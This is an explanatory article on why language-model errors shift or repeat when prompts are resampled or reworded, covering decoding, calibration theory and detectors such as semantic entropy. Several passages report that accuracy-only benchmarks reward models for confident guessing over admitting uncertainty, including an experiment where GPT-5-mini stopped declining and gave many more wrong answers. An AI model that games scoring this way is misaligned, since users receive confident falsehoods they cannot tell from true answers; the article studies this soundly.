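# Why language-model errors change when a prompt is reworded or repeated

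## How a model's answer can vary, and what counts as an error

A large language model is a program, trained on very large collections of text, that writes replies to prompts, the questions or instructions that users type in. Many of its mistakes read as fluently as correct answers. Researchers usually call these mistakes hallucinations, though they disagree about what the word covers.

Some mistakes change when a user repeats the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give a medical example. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets,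 a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, even though the instructions are the same. Other mistakes come back every time, for instance when a model has learned a common misconception from its training text.

### From a prompt to an answer

A model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The model takes in all the text so far, called the context, and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax function turns these scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. Separate software, called the decoder, uses the probabilities to pick a token and adds it to the end of the context. The cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

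Suppose a user asks what year the Aldermere bridge opened. (The bridge and the numbers are invented.) The right answer is 1931, and for simplicity each year counts as a single token. The model gives 1913 a probability of 0.5, 1931 a probability of 0.4 and 1928 a probability of 0.1.

What the user sees now depends on the decoder. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the answer is 1913 however often the user asks. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so the answer is 1931 about four times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may depart from the most probable token. The software divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one:

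| Temperature | 1913 (wrong) | 1931 (right) | 1928 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Division by zero is undefined, so programs treat a temperature of 0 as an instruction to decode greedily. A low temperature makes a model more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. In this example, a model that is right 40% of the time is never right under greedy decoding.

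Greedy decoding is also limited because it maximises the probability of the next token, not of the whole answer, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a model is asked who designed a bridge, and the answer takes two tokens. The first token is "John" with probability 0.6, but three surnames are equally likely to follow it, so each full name has a probability of only 0.2. The first token is "Edith" with probability 0.4, and "Marsh" follows it with probability 0.9, so "Edith Marsh" has a probability of 0.36. That makes "Edith Marsh" the most likely complete answer, but greedy decoding never produces it because it always picks "John" first.

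Each token that the decoder picks becomes part of the context for the next one, so an early draw can steer the rest. According to the same work, if every draw carries a 3% chance of an implausible token, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and a single such token derails everything after it. That last claim is probably too strong, since an odd word need not change the answer, but it does help explain how two runs with the same prompt can end up far apart.

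Users of some newer models can no longer set the temperature. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message that rejects any value except the default of 1 for GPT-5-mini. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same restriction for Claude 5 Sonnet. Outside researchers therefore cannot turn off the randomness when they repeat a prompt on these models.

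### Where the variation comes from

Random sampling is the most obvious reason for two answers to differ. Resampling means running the same prompt again with new random draws. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which computes random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal explain that two runs with the same seed, model, context and arithmetic will match token for token. But the arithmetic does not always match, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, even at temperature 0.

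Rewording a prompt means changing its phrasing, format or order without changing what it asks or adding information. This changes the context and therefore the probabilities of the possible answers, whereas resampling draws again from the same probabilities. For example, a model might give 1931 a probability of 0.4 when asked "When did the Aldermere bridge open?" and 0.7 when asked "The Aldermere bridge opened in which year?" Researchers who reword a prompt and also sample at random need several samples per wording to separate the two effects.

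A user who types the same words twice may not be giving the model the same input. Hydari and Iqbal note that many products add retrieved documents, saved memories or hidden instructions to the context, and this material can change between runs.

### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

A factual error is a confidently stated answer that gets a fact about the world wrong, such as "1913" in answer to the bridge question. A faithfulness error is a statement that contradicts a text the user supplied or is not supported by it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary claiming that the FDA rejected the vaccine contradicts the article.

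An answer can be wrong in one sense and right in the other. Suppose a newspaper misprints the bridge's opening date as 1951 instead of 1931, and a user asks for a summary of the article. A summary that gives 1951 is faithful to the article but false, so a grader checking it against the article would accept the date and a grader checking it against an encyclopaedia would reject it. The graders would reverse their verdicts on a summary that gives 1931, which is true but unfaithful.

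Kalai and colleagues use the older terms "intrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict the prompt and "extrinsic" for those that contradict the training data or the outside world. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination comes from asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. It answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, but the right answer is 1. The two categories overlap somewhat here, because the evidence is in the prompt but the answer is also false of the world. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) notes that some researchers also use "faithfulness" to describe whether a model's written-out reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer, which is different from fidelity to a text.

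A reply such as "I don't know" is not a factual error, because it asserts nothing false. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for strictly separating the two, because a confident falsehood gives the reader no cue to check it. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so. Researchers who report hallucination rates are therefore often measuring different things.

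### Repeated, shifting and recoverable errors

Suppose three different models each answer the bridge question ten times, with random sampling on:

| Pattern | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 1913 | 1913 | 1913 | 1913 | 1913 | 1913 | 1913 | 1913 | 1913 | 1913 |
| Shifting | 1913 | 1928 | 1940 | 1913 | 1905 | 1936 | 1928 | 1922 | 1913 | 1940 |
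| Recoverable | 1913 | 1913 | **1931** | 1928 | 1913 | **1931** | **1931** | 1913 | **1931** | 1913 |

A repeated error is the same wrong answer on every attempt. A shifting error is wrong on every attempt, but the answers differ, as with Kalai's three birthdays. An error is recoverable if some further attempt or rewording produces the right answer, as with sotorasib. Answers that mean the same thing, such as "1931" and "It opened in 1931", count as the same answer.

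The pattern depends on the conditions as well as on the model. A model with the probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 given earlier fits the recoverable row, but under greedy decoding it would fit the repeated row. Rewording can also recover a correct answer that resampling never produces. Kim and colleagues note that trying more wordings and settings can move a question from "never recovered" to "recovered" but not back, so they treat their labels as diagnostics and "not intrinsic model properties".

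The word "confabulation" has nearly opposite meanings in two research papers, both co-authored by Yarin Gal. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that change arbitrarily with details such as the random seed. This covers shifting errors and recoverable ones like the sotorasib error. Kim and colleagues use it for confident errors that no rewording or change of settings corrects, which covers both repeated and shifting errors. They call a recoverable error a "semantic illusion".

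### The success rate

The success rate, p, is the share of attempts at one question that a model gets right under stated conditions. It is 0.4 in the recoverable row. An answer of "I don't know" lowers p but does not count as an error, so 1 − p can be larger than the rate of factual errors.

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one right answer is

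1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 40% of the time (p = 0.4) will almost certainly give the right answer at least once in ten attempts (k = 10). The chance that all ten fail is 0.6^10, or about 0.006, so the chance of at least one right answer is about 0.99. This is less useful to someone who cannot tell which answer is right. Choosing the most common answer would not help with the bridge, because that answer, 1913, is wrong. The chance that all ten attempts are right is 0.4^10, or about one in ten thousand.

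Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that a run with no successes does not show that p is zero. If p = 0.1, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time, making a recoverable error look like a repeated or shifting one.

They also warn against using an average over many questions as p in the formula. Suppose a model has p = 0.8 for half of the questions on a test and p = 0 for the rest. The average is 0.4, and the formula would again give 0.99. In fact, ten attempts will yield a right answer on only half of the questions, because repetition doesn't help with the others. A model's errors therefore can't be judged recoverable or not from a single accuracy figure.

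*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows with simulations that substituting a success rate measured over a few attempts for p in the formula gives a biased estimate. The usual remedy, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, is to take all possible groups of k from the attempts made and calculate the fraction that contain at least one success. If one of ten attempts was right and k is 5, half of the possible groups contain it, so the estimate is 0.5. The naive calculation, 1 − 0.9^5, gives 0.41.

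The attempts may also not be independent. When a user asks again within the same conversation, the earlier answer is in the context and may make the next one more similar to it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that the gain from correlated attempts is smaller than the formula gives for independent ones.

### Noise and stable mechanisms

Noise is variation in the outcome caused by something irrelevant to the question, such as the random seed or the order of the options in a multiple-choice test. A stable mechanism is a process inside the model that makes a particular kind of wrong answer more likely whenever the same relevant conditions hold. An error can easily involve both, so errors can't be sorted into noise and stable mechanisms by whether they vary or return.

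The model in the bridge example is wrong 60% of the time. The seed determines which attempts go wrong, and that variation is noise. The 60% error rate doesn't depend on the seed, and it stays the same unless someone changes the model, the prompt or the settings. Milletarì and Kundu write, "Repeated attempts randomize the outcome, not this underlying probability." Something in training, perhaps web pages with the digits swapped, made 1913 more likely than 1931, and it affects every attempt, including the correct ones.

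Conversely, an answer can stay the same when a prompt is repeated but change when it is reworded. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so a model that uses it might answer 1931 every time to one wording of the question and 1913 every time to another, even if the difference in wording has nothing to do with the bridge. An answer that never changes under repetition is therefore weak evidence that the model is relying on anything relevant. Statisticians call the part of an error that stays the same on every attempt bias and the part that differs between attempts variance, but the split depends on what the experimenter varied.

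It is harder to explain what produces the probabilities. The training text may never have mentioned the date, so the model gives a plausible year. The model may have learned the date in some form that this prompt doesn't bring out, or it may have learned a false date from a bad source. Two dates may be almost equally probable. Or the right date may have been clearly the most probable, but the model happened to sample a different one.

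Farquhar and colleagues distinguish seed-sensitive errors from consistent ones, which they attribute to other mechanisms, such as misconceptions in the training data or systematic failures of reasoning. This is a reasonable first guess about the cause of a given error, but ten answers to one question rarely establish it. A near-tie between 1913 and 1931 could come from sources that disagree, or from a date that the model learned only weakly. Ten different years would suggest that the model doesn't know the date. But a model that hasn't learned the date can also give the same wrong year ten times, if its training made that year much more likely than the others.

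## What theory predicts about which errors vary

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic graders score highly. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some falsehoods likely even if the training text contains no errors, and that these falsehoods survive post-training because most tests reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in April 2026, presents a revised version of the argument. Three of its four authors work or have worked for OpenAI.

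These theorems concern only how often a model is wrong. To predict whether it will give the same wrong answer twice, we have to ask how each stage of training spreads probability over the possible answers.

### From generating to classifying

The proof starts with an easier task than writing: looking at a statement and deciding whether it is valid. Half of the statements in this imaginary test are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It accepts a statement if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

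error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, compares how often the model writes statements above the threshold with how often such statements occur in the training distribution, and is zero if the two match.

A model with no information about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 363/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365.

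The factor of two comes from the two ways to misclassify a statement. If the classifier accepts an error, the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If the classifier rejects valid statements that occur in real text, a model with a small δ must still write statements from below the threshold about as often as real text contains them. But only a few statements below the threshold are valid, and the model gives each a tiny probability, so most of what it writes from that region is false.

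The reduction is useful because statisticians already know why classifiers fail. The facts may follow no pattern, the model may be badly suited to the task, or the training data may contain errors. These causes lead to different expectations about what happens when a prompt is repeated.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays don't, so a model can't work out a birthday that its training text never mentions. To estimate how many such gaps there are, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 200 of 1,000 mentions of birthdays concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, about 20% of further mentions should concern people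 not yet covered.

They used this to derive a minimum rate of falsehoods for models that write without a prompt. Their example is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Such posts are easy to imitate, but nearly every imitation is false. If half of them appear exactly once in the training data, a base model that matches the statistics of the text should invent about half of the ones it writes.

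Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and to replies such as "I don't know". In their version the error rate is at least

singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer only once, and |E| is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question. With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the minimum is about 19% minus δ.

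The facts a model gets wrong needn't be the ones it saw only once in training. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple algorithm that memorises all its training data, including the once-seen facts, and invents only facts that aren't in the data. Its error rate is close to the proven minimum, so no proof could raise that minimum much without further assumptions.

### What calibration implies for repeated sampling

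Both proofs rely on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it writes with a given probability occur, on average, with that same frequency in natural language. This definition doesn't involve truth, and their proof links calibration to truth only by assuming that the training text is free of errors.

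Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because miscalibration makes their predictions worse. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model whose most common answer makes up 70% of its samples but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of that answer would improve the model's predictions, and they argue that pretraining should find such an easy improvement. But the model can make this improvement only if it can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing.

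They tested this on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped the answers by meaning and measured the share of the most common one. Base models that replied in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. For example, when the most common answer made up 70% of the samples, it was correct about 70% of the time. Calibration broke down when models reasoned step by step or after post-training with reinforcement learning.

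If a base model is calibrated, the share of its samples that give a particular answer is about the probability that the answer is correct. When the most common answer appears in 30% of samples, it is usually wrong, but the model's answers also vary. When it appears in 95% of samples, it is wrong on only about one such question in twenty. Errors that repeat across samples should therefore be rare over an ordinary set of questions. This is only an average, though, and a test made up of the questions where the 95% answer is wrong would produce mostly repeated errors.

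### Guesses should shift and imitated falsehoods should repeat

If a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, three attempts will give three different dates about 99% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, which fits this well. The evidence is weak, though, because it comes from three attempts at one question, and from a post-trained assistant rather than a base model.

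Guesses should also differ between models. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's 2001 dissertation and got three different wrong titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. In the *Nature* version, they asked three models what "PGGB" stands for, and the answers included "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

The prediction depends on how many answers are plausible and how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. A model that guesses at random between yes and no has a 1 in 16 chance of giving the same answer five times in a row. A model that has never seen the birthplace of an obscure French novelist might give Paris a probability of 0.9, because so many French novelists come from there. It would then answer "Paris" ten times out of ten about 35% of the time. The theorem on arbitrary facts excludes this case by assuming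 that every candidate is equally likely to be correct, which is often not true of real gaps in knowledge.

Falsehoods that are common in the training text should recur when a prompt is repeated, but only to the extent that the text is one-sided. Kalai and Vempala call them "imitative falsehoods", a term from Lin, Hilton and Evans, whose benchmark TruthfulQA (2022) tests whether models reproduce false things that people say. Suppose that 95 of 100 web pages say the fictional Aldermere bridge opened in 1913, and five give the correct date, 1931. A base model that matches its training text will answer 1913 about 95% of the time, and ten attempts will all give 1913 about 60% of the time. If only 60 pages said 1913 and the other 40 said 1931, ten attempts would almost certainly include the correct date at least once.

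The theory doesn't clearly predict whether errors that come from a badly suited model will vary. Kalai and colleagues illustrate these errors with a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He" both end in "out of", so the model can't distinguish them and must be wrong at least half the time on average about whether "her mind" or "his mind" follows. It could reach that average by choosing at random, so that its errors vary from one run to the next, or by always writing "his mind", so that it is always wrong after "She" and never after "He".

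DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in DEEPSEEK is another example, because the model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than as letters. Its answers varied only between 2 and 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts the letters reliably.

### Why a mere guess can also repeat

Post-training complicates these predictions, partly because of how developers score models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know"; the other, WildBench, gives a little. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini ranks higher by accuracy, with 20.6% right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on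 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the rest.

The same scoring also favours giving the same answer each time, although Kalai and colleagues don't make this point. Suppose the training text makes it 50% likely that the bridge opened in 1913, 40% likely that it opened in 1931 and 10% likely that it opened in 1928. On questions like this, a model that samples in those proportions is right 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 42% of the time, whereas a model that always gives the likeliest date is right 50% of the time. Training that rewards accuracy therefore pushes a model towards a single answer, even when the evidence for it is weak.

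There is evidence that post-training narrows the spread of answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-training harms calibration even where it improves accuracy. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites earlier findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback can "collapse" a model's output distribution. It also finds that differences between paraphrases account for a larger share of the variation in answers from the chat version of Llama 2 than from the base version. One would expect this if post-training led the model to settle on one guess for each wording without giving it a better basis for choosing that guess.

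Even moderate narrowing can mislead. Suppose a model's most likely guess has a probability of 0.3 and seven others have 0.1 each. The chance that ten attempts all give the most likely guess is about six in a million. If the probabilities are sharpened as much as a temperature of 0.25 would sharpen them, that guess rises to 0.92 and the chance of getting it ten times rises to 44%, although the sharpening adds no information about the question.

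This makes it harder to infer the cause of a repeated error. A model might get 100 questions wrong, 80 because it is guessing in this way and 20 because it has learned falsehoods that it always repeats. Before sharpening, practically every error that appears ten times out of ten is a learned falsehood. After sharpening, about 35 of the guesses also appear ten times out of ten, so learned falsehoods are only 20 of the roughly 55 repeated errors. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training removes some common misconceptions, which may lower this share further.

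An experiment in the *Nature* version gives some idea of how far guesses still shift in post-trained models. Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood; otherwise the reply became "I don't know". The published scores are accuracy and accuracy minus errors, so subtraction gives the error rates:

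| Model | Wrong before check | Wrong after check | Right before check | Right after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and a smaller share of the right ones. Most of their errors on these obscure questions therefore seem to vary, as the theory suggests guesses should. The check removed one third of Claude Opus 4.5's errors. Some of the surviving errors may be learned falsehoods and others sharpened guesses, but two answers per question aren't enough to tell them apart. The models also judged their own consistency, so some of the results may reflect bad judging.

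Developers could try to make agreement between samples a useful sign of correctness again. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a training method that rewards a model for correct answers and for agreement between samples that tracks correctness. The method is meant to avoid reinforcing wrong answers through "spurious agreement".

### Objections to the theory

Models have been notorious for inventing references, which the theory does not easily explain. Books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, on publishers' sites, CVs and reading lists, so few of them should be once-seen facts. Kalai and colleagues reply that their result gives only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store millions of titles. This is consistent with the theorem, but it means that a high error rate on often-repeated facts could never count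 against it.

The proofs also rely on idealised training data. Kalai and Vempala assume that documents are independent, that each contains at most one fact, and that no unseen fact is much likelier than the others. They note that errors in real training text should only add to the model's falsehoods, but that documents containing several facts might reduce them. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely confirm the predicted relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts seen only once in training.

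Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, as some readers have taken the theory to mean, because a model can decline to answer. Their preprint describes a trivial system that never hallucinates because it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system avoids errors by giving up calibration to ordinary text, in which people rarely admit ignorance when they should.

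The argument about scoring is the least secure part. It proves that common tests reward guessing, but not that they caused models to guess. The best evidence for it comes from an experiment that told GPT-5-mini only correct answers would earn credit. Kalai and colleagues report that its refusals on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The model's behaviour clearly changes with the stated scoring rule, and most of the additional answers were wrong. Developers' reliance on accuracy scores could plausibly have produced the same behaviour during training, but this experiment didn't test that.

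## Asking exactly the same question again

If guesses change between runs and learned falsehoods recur, running the same prompt many times should help to tell them apart. Researchers took up resampling in 2023 for a more practical purpose, to find likely errors without looking anything up. They treated disagreement between a model's answers as a warning sign. This method can't find errors that recur, which researchers didn't start counting until some time later.

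### Comparing a passage with its own resamples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model that has learned facts about a person will repeat them in every sample, whereas invented facts will differ and contradict each other. They used GPT-3 to write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individuals, and then 20 more passages from each prompt at temperature 1. For each sentence in the original passage, they used ChatGPT to judge whether each of the 20 new passages supported it. A sentence that 15 of the 20 don't support gets a score of 0.75.

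Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly wrong. A passage's average score correlated at 0.78 with the annotators' ratings, compared with at most 0.58 for measures based on the probabilities GPT-3 gave its own tokens. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation only to 0.76.

When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation rose to 0.86. Some of the increase probably comes from falsehoods that GPT-3 repeated across samples, which can be detected only by checking an outside source. But the samples may also have left out true details that the article includes, so the increase doesn't measure how many errors recurred.

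Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), for example, includes a version that compares the wording of a greedy answer with that of high-temperature samples.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

"Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer, so comparing wordings can make a rephrasing look like a different answer. To deal with this, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers are spread over different meanings.

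The method has three steps. The first is to sample several answers to the same prompt. The second is to sort them into groups that share a meaning, using a smaller language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other. The smaller model sees the question along with each answer, since "1931" implies "The bridge opened in 1931" only as a reply to a question about when the bridge opened. The third step is to work out the probability P(c) of each group c and calculate

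semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Kuhn and colleagues estimated P(c) from the probabilities the model gave to the sampled sentences. Farquhar and colleagues added a simpler version for models whose probabilities aren't available, in which P(c) is the share of samples in the group.

Suppose a model answers the question about the Aldermere bridge ten times, giving 1913 five times, 1931 three times and 1928 twice. With natural logarithms, the three groups contribute 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322, so the semantic entropy is about 1.03 nats. If all ten answers are 1913, the only group has probability 1, and the entropy is 0 because log 1 = 0. Ten different years would give the maximum for ten samples, log 10, or about 2.30.

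The formula doesn't use the correct answer. The 5/3/2 split has an entropy of 1.03 whether the right year is the most common answer, the least common or absent, so a high value can't distinguish a shifting error from a recoverable one. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Wrong answers vary more than right ones. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from OPT, a base model with 30 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The ten answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings on questions the model got wrong and 1.89 on questions it got right. On CoQA, where the model first read a passage containing the answer, the averages were 1.77 and 1.27. Answers also vary on questions a model gets right, so it could get many of them wrong on the next attempt.

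Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with its AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. It worked best at a temperature of 0.5. Lower temperatures made the samples too similar to be very informative, and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

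Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including biomedical questions and arithmetic word problems, and found an average score of 0.79. One of their examples is a question about the function of STARD10, a protein that carries lipids. Llama 2 Chat answered that the protein inhibits the mTOR signalling pathway. In further samples, it answered variously that the protein organises the cell's skeleton, suppresses genetic recombination or regulates lipid metabolism. When asked which country has fado as its national music, the model answered Portugal every time.

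Longer texts need an extra step, because a model may mention different facts in each sample. For biographies of 21 little-known people, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's text into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. This let them find unstable claims in an otherwise stable passage.

Farquhar and colleagues concluded that arbitrary errors are "a principal category of errors" because semantic entropy, which can find only errors that vary, outperformed a classifier that could in principle have found every kind. This is fairly weak evidence, since the classifier scored only 0.69 and may have been a poor one. The comparison also doesn't show how many errors recur. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement of the research, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch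 that."

The grouping step also makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its judgements by hand and found about 93% correct on TriviaQA and 96% on CoQA. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared two versions of the step with a human rater on a different set of questions and found that they agreed with the rater on roughly 80 to 90% of pairs of answers. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, which made a model giving consistent answers appear uncertain. Such errors matter little for a rough ranking of questions by risk, but they can distort a count of repeated errors, because one misjudged pair can make a unanimous set of answers look divided.

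### Wrong answers that survive fifteen samples

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that semantic entropy misses. For each question that a model answered wrongly under greedy decoding, they drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. If all 16 answers had the same meaning by the mutual-implication test, they called the error "self-consistent", which is a repeated error in the sense used here. They called every other error "inconsistent", a category that combines shifting and recoverable errors and includes cases where 15 of the 16 answers agree and one differs.

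The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The models were nine post-trained versions of Qwen and Llama with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the nine, graded the answers, and a human check of 300 grades found only one disagreement.

Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a growing share of all errors as models improve. As a hypothetical example, if a small model made 300 inconsistent errors and 100 repeated ones, and a large model made 100 of each, the share of repeated errors would rise from a quarter to a half.

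Scale may change which questions a model repeatedly gets wrong, even though Tan and colleagues found a stable total. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's repeated errors but consistently give the same wrong answer to other questions, whose answers varied in the smaller model. Checking this would require tracking individual questions across model sizes.

They then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from right answers. The two test sets contained equal numbers of wrong answers, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

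| Method | Inconsistent errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a classifier trained on a second model's activity | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Across four models and both sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated ones. Scores were lower on repeated errors largely because of how Tan and colleagues defined those errors. They selected errors whose samples agreed, then tested a method that measures disagreement. If every repeated error had an entropy of exactly zero, none could rank above a right answer, and the score could not exceed 0.5.

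The other methods are more informative because they don't compare samples. They all did worse on repeated errors too, which suggests that a model's repeated errors resemble its right answers in more than their stability. The resemblance isn't complete for Llama 3.1 8B, whose repeated errors still tended to have slightly lower token probabilities than its right answers. But for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, token probability scored only 0.46.

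Adding a second model helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. If most repeated errors came from misconceptions common on the web, we would expect much more overlap, since developers train their models on similar text. The low figure fits better with each model settling on its own guesses, which the theory of guessing allows once post-training has narrowed the range of answers.

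This result is limited in two ways. The Llama model is five times larger and presumably knows some of the answers that the Qwen model lacks. The unanimity test is also very strict. Even if the Llama model gave the same wrong answer 95% of the time, it would pass on fewer than half of the questions. Correcting for this would raise 9.6% to about 21%, which is still a minority. Tan and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as candidates.

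### How the count depends on temperature and sample size

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 95% of the time at the temperature in use. The chance that 15 draws all produce it is 0.95^15, or about 46%. Requiring 15 matching answers would therefore classify more than half of such errors as inconsistent, although most users would never see a different answer.

Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. The table below shows the chance that every run gives the same wrong answer, based on that answer's probability at temperature 1. For simplicity, each answer is a single token, and one rival answer has all the remaining probability.

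| Probability at temperature 1 | 10 draws, temperature 1 | 15 draws, temperature 1 | 15 draws, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 86% | over 99% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 46% | 96% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 4% | 40% |
| 0.60 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

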